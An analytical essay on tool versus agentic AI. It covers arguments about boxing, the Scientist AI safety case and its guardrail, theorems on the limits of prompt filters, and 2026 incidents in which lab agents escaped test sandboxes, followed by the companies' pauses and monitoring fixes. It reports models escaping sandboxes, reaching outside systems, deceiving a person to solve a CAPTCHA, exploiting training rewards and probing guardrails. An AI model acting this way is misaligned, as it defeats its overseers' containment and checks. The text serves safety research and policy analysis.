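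Companies then trained models to take actions effectively. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve its CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training for effectiveness tends to make AIs more driven, whatever their engineers intend. Two incidents can't establish that tendency, but they show systems sold as assistants making plans that nobody had asked for.

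In 2025 agents became ordinary products. OpenAI's Deep Research searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a programmer's files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, about 31% said they used AI agents at work at least occasionally, while 52% either didn't use them or kept to simpler AI tools. By 2026 some agents worked for much longer. OpenAI's model, for example, spent days on the Navier–Stokes problem and must have decided many times what to try next.

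This supports Gwern's claim about what people would build and buy, though tools have kept a large market. Claude Code also illustrates the argument about delay, since by default it needs the user's approval to run most commands, but users can turn this requirement off. The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Models gained most of their knowledge from training on prediction, as the advocates of specialisation said they would, but gained much of their skill at long tasks from training on the results of actions.

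It also supports much of Yudkowsky and Soares's blunt claim that developers "won't" box their systems. They note that even an AI without internet access during training usually runs on computers that have it, and that Microsoft and Apple have promoted assistants that can see a user's email, photographs and calendar. People could not monitor so many interactions even if they wanted to. A 2024 paper they cite reports 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models, 19 of which let an attacker run code remotely. Their claim accurately describes the commercial default, but it is too strong as a universal claim because the same companies do use sandboxes for tests and for some products, with mixed success.

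### The argument from competition

Even a perfectly safe tool might not make the world safe. Byrnes suspects that tool AI would help with safety, but he expects it to be too weak to matter much. He thinks an agent that chooses what to think about, tries things and follows up on surprises can invent things that a non-agentic system can't. While the careful developer uses its tool, another group builds an agentic AGI, and if that AGI gets out of control, the tool's owner can't stop it. He objected to the AI that knows only mathematics for the same reason.

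The argument assumes that a tool is too weak to prevent or withstand a dangerous agent, and that somebody will go on to build such an agent. If both are true, non-agentic design can't replace alignment, although it may still reduce the risk from the developer who adopts it.

Nobody has tested the first premise fairly, by giving the same computing power to a general system trained only to predict and to one trained to act, then comparing what people can do with each. AlphaGo comes close, but Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice, which suit an agent unusually well. The comparison should include people because a scientist with a strong tool can run experiments, notice surprises and ask new questions, so the pair can do much of what Byrnes says the tool can't. They would be slower than an autonomous system, perhaps fatally so in a fight against one. But they might be fast enough to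 repair vulnerable software, work out how to detect dangerous projects or persuade governments to act before any such fight. The premise is therefore doubtful for the years before an emergency, though it is plausible during one.

A powerful tool could even make matters worse. *llms as a planning overhang*, an EA Forum post, warns that language models good at planning will speed up future agents, which can use their plans. It considers restricting agents and promoting tools, but doubts that this would last, because researchers love making things. It therefore raises the possibility of doing the opposite, speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that influential agents appear while there is less for them to exploit. That would certainly bring the danger forward, to avoid a worse version that might never come. The post's first premise also weakens its worry,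 because plans good enough to strengthen an agent so much ought to help the people defending against it.

The second premise has already come true for agents of moderate ability. Whether it holds for AGI depends partly on why developers race. Robert Wiblin interviewed Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). Karnofsky rejected the common view that everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to compete. If he is right, promising developers that their rivals will also stop would not be enough, because some developers don't want to stop.

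### Two claims that people run together

Some defenders of non-agentic AI complain that their critics switch between claiming that a safe tool is hard to build and claiming that somebody else will build agents. When asked to support the first claim, critics often give arguments for the second, and Gwern's essay is a common example. The difference matters because the claims call for different responses. If safe tools are feasible and the only problem is other people building agents, a good plan would be to build an oracle and ask it how to deal with those people.

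The complaint is fair, although the claims are connected in one way. If agents are easier to build or more capable at each stage, a safe tool may arrive too late to help. Anyone who argues this has to show how large the agents' lead would be. Agents might also have disadvantages, since an AI that pursues the wrong goals is a poor product.

In his 2019 defence of oracle research, Byrnes gave several replies to the argument from competition. He wrote that a weak oracle could advise people on how to build a stronger oracle or a safe agent. He also argued that people would still need to restrain themselves if they had a safe agent, because an agent without restraints will always be more effective than one with them. In his view, if humanity has to agree to stop somewhere, it might as well stop at oracles, which could already provide new technology and clearer thinking. He also thought that stopping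 there would leave a higher technical barrier, because a rogue employee could delete the code that makes a careful agent ask permission, but would have to do more work to turn an oracle into an agent.

People quickly connected GPT-3 to a command line, which weakens the point about the barrier. The point about restraint has held up better. It also means that the argument from competition counts against alignment, since a company that learned to build an aligned agent would still face rivals who did not bother to align theirs. An aligned agent might defend people against those rivals better than a tool could, but that again depends on how much weaker a tool would be. Byrnes's current view rests on the claim that it would be much weaker.

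### Tools by law

Karnofsky had considered the argument from competition in 2012 and drawn a different conclusion. He argued that someone who releases an untested agent to gain power is already ignoring ordinary caution, so there is no reason to expect that person to slow down and apply a theory of friendliness. He thought the answer was security measures to stop people from launching such agents.

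Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, turned this idea into a policy programme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines the AGI he wants to prevent as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Systems with one or two of these properties would remain legal, such as a superhuman protein designer or a knowledgeable general assistant that doesn't act by itself. He proposes that governments track large stocks of computing power and limit computation to 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, while safer designs would face lighter rules.

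The caps are practical because computing power is easier to observe than motives. Commenters on the 2019 post had already noted that few factories make advanced chips, and that large data centres are expensive and can be detected by their electricity use. They also warned that if a cap limits research while chips keep improving, a developer who later breaks the rule could advance suddenly.

However, a cap on computing power does not distinguish tools from agents, because the same model can serve as either. The law would need a separate test for autonomy, which would be harder to enforce than a cap. One commenter asked whether a voice assistant that could telephone a hospital would count as an agent. Byrnes said it would, but he wanted to ban only agents with a general model of the world, and said he wasn't sure how to draw that line. Another commenter predicted that a company with a profitable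 system would insist at every upgrade that it was still only narrow AI.

These are serious difficulties, but they concern enforcement, and many laws are useful even though governments enforce them imperfectly. The tool would also have less to do under Aguirre's plan than Byrnes's objection assumes. States would do most of the work of protecting the world from other people's agents, and the tool would only have to be useful enough that people were willing to do without the agent.

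## Scientist AI, a predictor trained without goals

Under Aguirre's plan, developers could still build tools, but they would need a way to train a very capable system that remains a tool. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. They wanted Scientist AI to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build superintelligence more safely than they could with agents. Michael Cohen also designed BoMAI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then made a formal safety case for Scientist AI's central component.

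The programme responds to what Bengio and colleagues call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that may not show in a system's answers. They think ordinary training encourages it in two ways. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and people write to further their own aims. Developers then reward the answers that evaluators like, which teaches the model to influence its readers. Flattery is a mild result, and deception or resistance to shutdown would be more serious.

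*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from 2026 by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants a system with great intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed in this sense if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. Suppose a program that forecasts fires is trained with a standard logarithmic penalty for errors. Its best forecast for a building with a 20% risk of fire is 20%. If the designers double the penalty for errors when a fire occurs, the best-scoring forecast rises to 33%, and the program now favours one outcome for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

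### Keeping claims apart from facts

If people flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model trained on that text would become more likely to write it. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the data before training, a step it calls contextualization. It puts direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements into a special factual form. It turns nearly everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, into a record of who said it, when and where. For example, "the Earth is flat" could become a record that the Flat Earth Society published that sentence, which is true even if the sentence is false.

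Outside mathematics and the sciences, this leaves the system few plain facts to learn from. When a record shows that someone claimed *x*, the system must therefore consider "*x* is true" as one possible explanation, which lets it learn from what people say without learning to repeat it. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working. A careful laboratory would report success 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so a favourable report raises the probability to 90%. Advertisements from someone who would praise the drug in either case leave the probability at 50%, however many there are.

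The rewriting also lets users ask either what a person would say about *x* or, using the factual form, how probable *x* is. Current language models do not clearly separate these two questions.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting but give no algorithm for it. Rewriting would be hard to automate, because a single news article may mix measurements, quotations and guesses. Their rule for doubtful cases is to record a statement as a claim rather than a fact. This is sensible, because the system would treat a falsehood recorded as a fact as certain, whereas recording a fact as a claim only makes it count for less. When Bengio (2025) presented *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a listener warned that attackers could exploit the method by planting data. Bengio answered that only material known to be true would be labelled as fact. That protects against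 ordinary lies, but the safety case does not cover an attack on the rewriting program itself.

### From a question to an answer

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and estimates

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

*D*ₙ is the set of *n* rewritten records. *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities the system assigns before it sees any data. It favours explanations with short descriptions. *P*ₙ, the Bayesian posterior, is what an ideal reasoner with that prior would believe after seeing all the records. Nobody can compute it exactly for a model of the whole world, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The network starts from random weights because an existing language model would already have learned from unrewritten text.

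Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model the system can express, not on how an answer affects its reader. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. A second component, the Explainer, can propose statements that bear on the question, such as "the compound made in the second step is stable". The Predictor then judges them. If it gives that statement a 60% chance of being true, and gives the recipe an 85% chance of working if it is true and 10% if it isn't, the answer is

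0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.55

A real answer would average over many such explanations. The Explainer's suggestions may be creative, and even misleading, because the Predictor sets how much weight each one gets. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. The Lean kernel is such a verifier for mathematical proofs. But it follows fixed rules, while the Predictor is a trained network, so the comparison holds only if the training worked.

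Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, calls these components and decides what to release. If the system needs to search a database or use some other tool, the scaffold does this under rules that people can read and audit. It also runs the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the risk of some harm *H* that the designers have described in words. The increase is

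Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold)

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In LawZero's example, releasing the 55% estimate would lead to harm with a probability of 30%. Suppose the probability would be 1% if the system gave no answer. Releasing the estimate would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 30:70, which is about 42 times higher, so Δ is about 3.7. With a threshold of 0.1, the system would return only the symbol "noprediction". A user who asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 would get LawZero's illustrative answer of 5%, because that forecast hardly affects the chance of any harm.

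A text that orders the system to ignore its instructions should have little effect, because the system treats it only as a record that somebody wrote those words. When a forecast could be self-fulfilling, the scaffold looks for an answer that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, it can choose the safest.

The guardrail has weaknesses that better training alone would not remove. A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09 would all pass a threshold of 0.1, but if their effects added up, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the total risk allowed across the whole deployment. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true when a doctor needs one urgently. And because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, it will also fail to block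 answers about any danger the Predictor badly underrates.

### Training that takes no account of consequences

If training rewarded a Predictor for forecasts that came true, the Predictor might learn to influence events to match its forecasts, like the oracle that ruined a bank to improve its score. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts his team's defeat and then plays badly.

Consequence-invariance should prevent this. Informally, training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. The data stay fixed during a training run, and answers are judged only by how closely they match the posterior. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. It also rules out comparing several trained versions in use and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. A company would also break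 the rule if its managers dropped a version because customers disliked its answers.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If people record what those answers caused, the records can be added to the data for a new training run, where they are used as evidence and not to score the answers.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities, and let σ*Q* be the Predictor *Q* after the same relabelling. The training objective *J*, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, is consequence-invariant if

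*J*(σ*Q*) = *J*(*Q*) for every such σ

Each training step must have the same symmetry, so that the relabelled Predictor is as likely to undergo the relabelled change as the original Predictor is to undergo the original change. For example, suppose a fair coin will decide next year which of two laboratories receives a grant, so the posterior gives each a 50% chance. An invariant objective penalises a forecast of 60% for the first laboratory exactly as much as a forecast of 40%. An objective that rewarded forecasts for helping the first laboratory would treat these two forecasts differently.

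A Predictor can also be consequence-invariant, and Bengio and colleagues show what this would prevent using a marker that moves left or right along a number line. Each published forecast slightly changes the marker's next step. To bring the marker to +5 from anywhere, a Predictor would have to push it right from both 3 and −3. An invariant Predictor can't do this, because if it pushes right at 3, it has to push left equally hard at −3. But it could still steer the marker to 0 by pushing left at 3 and equally hard right at −3. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is invariant, but they require the symmetry only of training, since an untrained network will make asymmetric errors. They admit that even this is difficult to test from outside, and they have not fully worked out how the formal property relates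 to the informal rule.

Unlike BoMAI, which pursues reward inside a locked room, the Predictor is meant to have no preference that would need locking up.

### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Training that targets the posterior still only approximates it, and the errors might happen to serve a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely for harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor would have to understate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way for the system to escape human oversight.

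Bengio illustrated the rarity with the game of Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough and a player must find such a move 100 times, random play succeeds with a probability of 0.01^100, or 10^−200. In the safety case's similar example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

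The theorem itself does not assume independence. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit that the designers have chosen, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior *P*ₙ supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The proof sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, meaning their value of *J*, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

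P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous within each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common within a band, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1, so it would not limit the risk.

The proof is short once *C* and *R* are given, so the case for safety depends on whether both are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a Predictor can differ from the posterior in an enormous number of ways, few of which support any one harmful plan. In an idealised case with a billion independent directions of error, 10,000 of them relevant to a plan, only 1/100,000 of an average Predictor's squared error would lie in those 10,000 directions.

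Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A single fault, such as underrating all chemical hazards, could produce thousands of wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad fault usually raises the loss and so moves the Predictor into a worse band. They also require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, so that such faults show up in the loss. But they acknowledge that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if harmful errors lay in directions that the loss barely penalises.

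The rarity of dangerous Predictors before training also doesn't prove that training won't produce one. Winning Go strategies are extremely rare among random ones, but AlphaGo's training found them because it rewarded winning. An accurate Predictor is just as improbable at the start, and training has to find that too. So the argument depends heavily on *C*, and on whether the features that make a Predictor accurate also make it more likely to be dangerous. An accurate model of the world must include models of scheming people. Training doesn't reward those models for taking control of the Predictor's answers, which is a good reason to expect *C* to be small, but accuracy and danger could still tend to occur together for some unforeseen reason.

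Researchers could test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with about the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

A simpler result needs no assumption about *C*. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, making the system as safe as one that used the exact posterior behind the same guardrail. The 2025 proposal relies on this result to claim that more computing power makes Scientist AI safer, whereas it tends to make current systems more prone to deception. The result does not cover the imperfect Predictors that people would have to use until then.

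### What the safety case assumes and leaves out

The arguments for accuracy and safety need the following assumptions:

- The rewriting is reliable, and nobody has chosen the data or the prior in order to steer events.
- The data contain enough information, the system can express a correct model of the world, and the causal laws that held in the past continue to hold.
- Facts about the world explain the records better than a mere list of who said what, and words keep their ordinary meanings when the system applies them to things nobody has observed.
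- Training approaches the posterior and never rewards consequences.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training does not make them much more common.
- The guardrail would be adequate if it used the exact posterior.

Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Physical laws will almost certainly continue to hold. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect posterior, since that depends on what can be learned from the data about each danger.

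The safety case covers hidden goals in the Predictor. It explicitly excludes misuse of an honest Predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, interactions between several Predictors, and agents that someone builds on top of one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, repeats the main exclusions for a general audience.

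The argument that harmful errors must be coordinated does not cover isolated mistakes, and in the toxin example one mistake might be enough to cause harm. If the Predictor wrongly judged a single dangerous answer to be harmless, the scaffold would release it. To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only about facts, not about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. That would also exclude many questions about economics, politics and war, unless the operators gave some users wider access.

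Excluding agents matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good Predictor would keep the information a language model needs to choose the next word. A programmer could therefore make it part of an agent, as someone did with GPT-3, by repeatedly asking it what a skilled hacker would type next and running the answer. The Predictor might still have no goals, but the whole system would act as if it had the hacker's goals.

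### Could the Predictor hide what it knows?

A system might represent something correctly inside its network and still give a different answer. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio does not claim to have solved it. In his talk, he treated the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argued that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers would be right, although it might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. This limitation is acceptable for a cautious guardrail, which can refuse any action that the Predictor does not confidently rate as safe.

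Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio proposes that the guardrail check whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a certain range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer, even if finding it takes a lot of computation.

This guarantee applies to typical questions after enough training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may still be confidently wrong about rare ones. This is a serious limitation for a guardrail on an AI agent, because a hostile agent could search for those errors. Bengio told his audience that the agents would need designs that stop them from attacking the guardrail this way, and that he had plans for them.

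The Explainer offers another partial defence, because it states its reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor must give those statements consistent probabilities, so a false justification should raise the loss. But a network may use internal patterns that no sentence expresses, and Bengio and colleagues concede that these could contain beliefs the Explainer never reveals. They then rely instead on the argument that dangerous patterns of error are rare. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that statements about unobserved things gradually change their meaning inside the system. The guardrail might then give an accurate probability for something other than harm.

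The safety case reports no experiments but proposes several, such as checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and whether it separates "*x* is true" from "someone said *x*" in fields where its training data is mostly claims. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales.

### Advice, experiments and rivals

A goalless adviser can still lead people to create an agent, as could the tool AI that a hospital asked to shorten its waiting lists. The Predictor would not have chosen its answer to gain influence, which makes it safer than an adviser with its own plans. The guardrail might also withhold the answer if the agent seemed likely to cause harm. But if the danger lay several steps ahead and the data gave little sign of it, an honest Predictor could miss it. LawZero itself plans to research agents that contain the Predictor.

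Another objection is that a system that never acts may be unable to learn what causes what. Suppose people who take a vitamin have a 6% risk of some disease and other people have a 10% risk. The vitamin may prevent the disease, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. If both theories fit the data equally well, the Predictor should give an 8% risk for someone who starts taking the vitamin on a doctor's orders. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this and say the system has no drive to resolve such doubts. A trial could settle the question, but a person would have to run it.

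This objection identifies a drawback of passive learning but does not show that it fails. The training data already include the results of vast numbers of human experiments, and under the 2025 proposal people could also use the system's probabilities to design new ones. Science would advance more slowly than with an AI that ran its own laboratory, perhaps much more slowly in some fields. The drawback is different for a guardrail, because trying a new kind of action may be the only way to learn whether it is harmful. The guardrail would then have to refuse the action or accept a risk that it could not estimate well.

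As with other tools, rivals might build agents that outperform Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues answer that the whole system can still search, compute and use tools, as long as the scaffold controls these activities and the Predictor does not learn from their effects on the world. LawZero also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail on other companies' agents, so it would not have to outperform them. This is a better reply than is available for most tool AI designs, but it helps only with developers who agree to install the guardrail.

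### Filtering a stronger system

A guardrail must also be able to recognise what a powerful agent is doing. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits on this. Their main theorem concerns filters that inspect prompts before a language model receives them. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts, about as fast as the innocent source, such that

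- the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. It also assumes that the filter can't use the model's internal workings and must let innocent prompts through with high probability.

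Another theorem shows that, for every language model, there is a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and neither the filter nor the model can consult the standard of harm while running.

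Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. They point out that the 2025 proposal already accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. They question why anyone would then run the untrusted system, since Scientist AI would be about as capable and would probably cost about as much. They also argue that it makes little sense to have one Scientist AI check another, because the second is unnecessary if the design is trustworthy.

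The theorems establish that some models defeat every filter of a given kind, not that every agent can defeat every guardrail, and Ball and colleagues accept that their particular example may be contrived. The theorem on prompts assumes that a guardrail doesn't block innocent requests, but a guardrail could block those it can't interpret, which would make the system less useful. The theorem also doesn't cover guardrails that can examine an agent's weights. The result does rule out a general guarantee for a fast Predictor that uses little compute and monitors a much more powerful agent from outside.

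Companies would still run the agent because they already have agents and will keep using them, and because a system that gives probabilities is no substitute for one that acts. But if checking each action with a good guardrail takes about as much computation as choosing it, companies that want fast, cheap agents will be tempted to use a weaker check.

### An alternative to alignment, or a form of it?

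If an AI is aligned when it has the motives its designers intended, then a Predictor intended to have no preferences about events is aligned if it has none. LawZero's programme is therefore better described as an attempt to solve an easier version of the alignment problem than as a way around it. Designers of an aligned agent have to decide what it should want and then train it to want that. Deciding is much simpler for the Predictor, as it is for an oracle, but training still has to produce what the designers intended. Consequence-invariance and the safety bound are an attempt to show that it would, and like other such attempts, they could fail because nobody can yet confirm what a large network has learned.

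The guardrail brings human values back in, because someone has to define *H*. Bengio said in his talk that this should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. He and his colleagues note that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because training does not push the Predictor to get around it. That argument is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but much weaker for a guardrail on an agent, because an agent that keeps looking for actions the guardrail will allow is optimising against the definition. It could find gaps in *H* like the one in the written rule for the painkiller pump.

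LawZero says its training should produce an AI that neither flatters people nor schemes, but that isn't virtuous either. The Predictor could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle. If the design worked, people could have a very capable adviser without first teaching it what is good. They would still have to align any agent they wanted to trust with actions the guardrail couldn't check. Even if the safety bound proved too optimistic, separating claims from facts and no longer training for approval would probably make an AI's answers more honest than those of current assistants.

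## Test sandboxes at AI laboratories in 2026

LawZero is developing a predictor without goals, while other developers train agents by rewarding them for results. An agent's motives can change a great deal during this training, so the case for boxing is strongest then, when the system needs a place where its failures won't hurt anyone.

Byrnes argues that a sandbox can help make brain-like AGI safe even if the AGI would eventually escape. Such an AGI would learn from scratch, so for a time nobody could predict its motives. Developers would use that period to correct its motives until it was willing to accept further correction. Byrnes describes a race between this process and the AGI's escape. If correction takes 30 days, and the AGI would need 20 days to escape an ordinary sandbox and 60 to escape a better one, only the better sandbox gives developers enough time. Containing the AGI until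 its motives are corrected is much easier than containing a hostile superintelligence forever.

The sandbox only gives developers time to correct the AI's motives. Byrnes wants it to be convenient as well as secure because developers will otherwise choose something less safe. He hopes people will come to see it as normal to train a powerful new model on a machine with no network connection as a precaution, but he thinks the field has been moving in the opposite direction.

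Language models also learn bad habits during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a copy saved before these habits appeared. Developers can recover this way only if the model has done nothing irreversible outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a similar reason for relying more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment.

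### Three failures of isolation

In July, OpenAI agents that should have stayed in a test sandbox broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that should have been using a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

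In a fourth case from the same summer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the case provides little evidence about boxing.

### What the companies paused

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
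| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, from September |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity tests of those models | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |

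The Hugging Face incident was only one reason for OpenAI's first pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

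According to IANS, OpenAI chose not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour. A correct penalty may prevent a repetition, but it comes after the act. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted other frontier training on 1 October.

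Some precautions were not responses to the incidents. In April, before anyone knew of the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also began a security effort, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company more recently delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any safety incident.

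These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept delay to repair a sandbox, though Yudkowsky and Soares's "won't" suggests otherwise. But the pauses were short, and a pause at one company does not slow its rivals. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that when OpenAI called for common standards in November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause.

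### Stronger walls and faster alarms

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier to detect escape attempts. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also wrote rules for outside organisations that test its models with the usual cyber safeguards reduced. The sandbox should normally have no internet connection, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution somewhere it shouldn't.

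One rule is that testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Anthropic's models had been told they had no access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. The new wording is sensible, but it works only if the model is inclined to obey. In Bostrom's terms, it relies on the model's motivation and does not make the sandbox more secure.

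OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has tried to arrange its networks so that one compromised program or service can't open a path to the outside. It has also greatly expanded its monitoring, with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers, which can alert a person. If the staff who receive a top-priority alert can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. In August OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored. That is a lot, but probably acceptable for a company that can't otherwise train its models safely.

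OpenAI tested the new system on a recording of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. This was an easy test, because the designers already knew about the incident. The system faced a harder test in September, when it raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

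By November OpenAI had a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work also stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If this works, it fixes what failed in September, but a fast shutdown doesn't help if nobody notices the escape.

Other developers may not have to build all this themselves. In late September, the chipmaker Nvidia introduced an open-source platform designed to keep AI agents inside their sandboxes, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is close to what Byrnes asked for, if developers find it convenient enough to use.

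### Training that pushes against the walls

Bad training can make an AI's motives worse, whereas Byrnes's race assumes that training gradually improves them. Anthropic demonstrated this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn reward by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked systems outside it. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

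Another language model simulated the results of every action in these tests, so they show a tendency to attempt escape but not the ability to escape from a real sandbox. Anthropic does not claim that cheating during training is the only cause of such behaviour. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to fix their training tasks as well as their sandboxes, since a model that has learned to cheat will probe its sandbox for weaknesses more often.

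### OpenAI's call for safety cases

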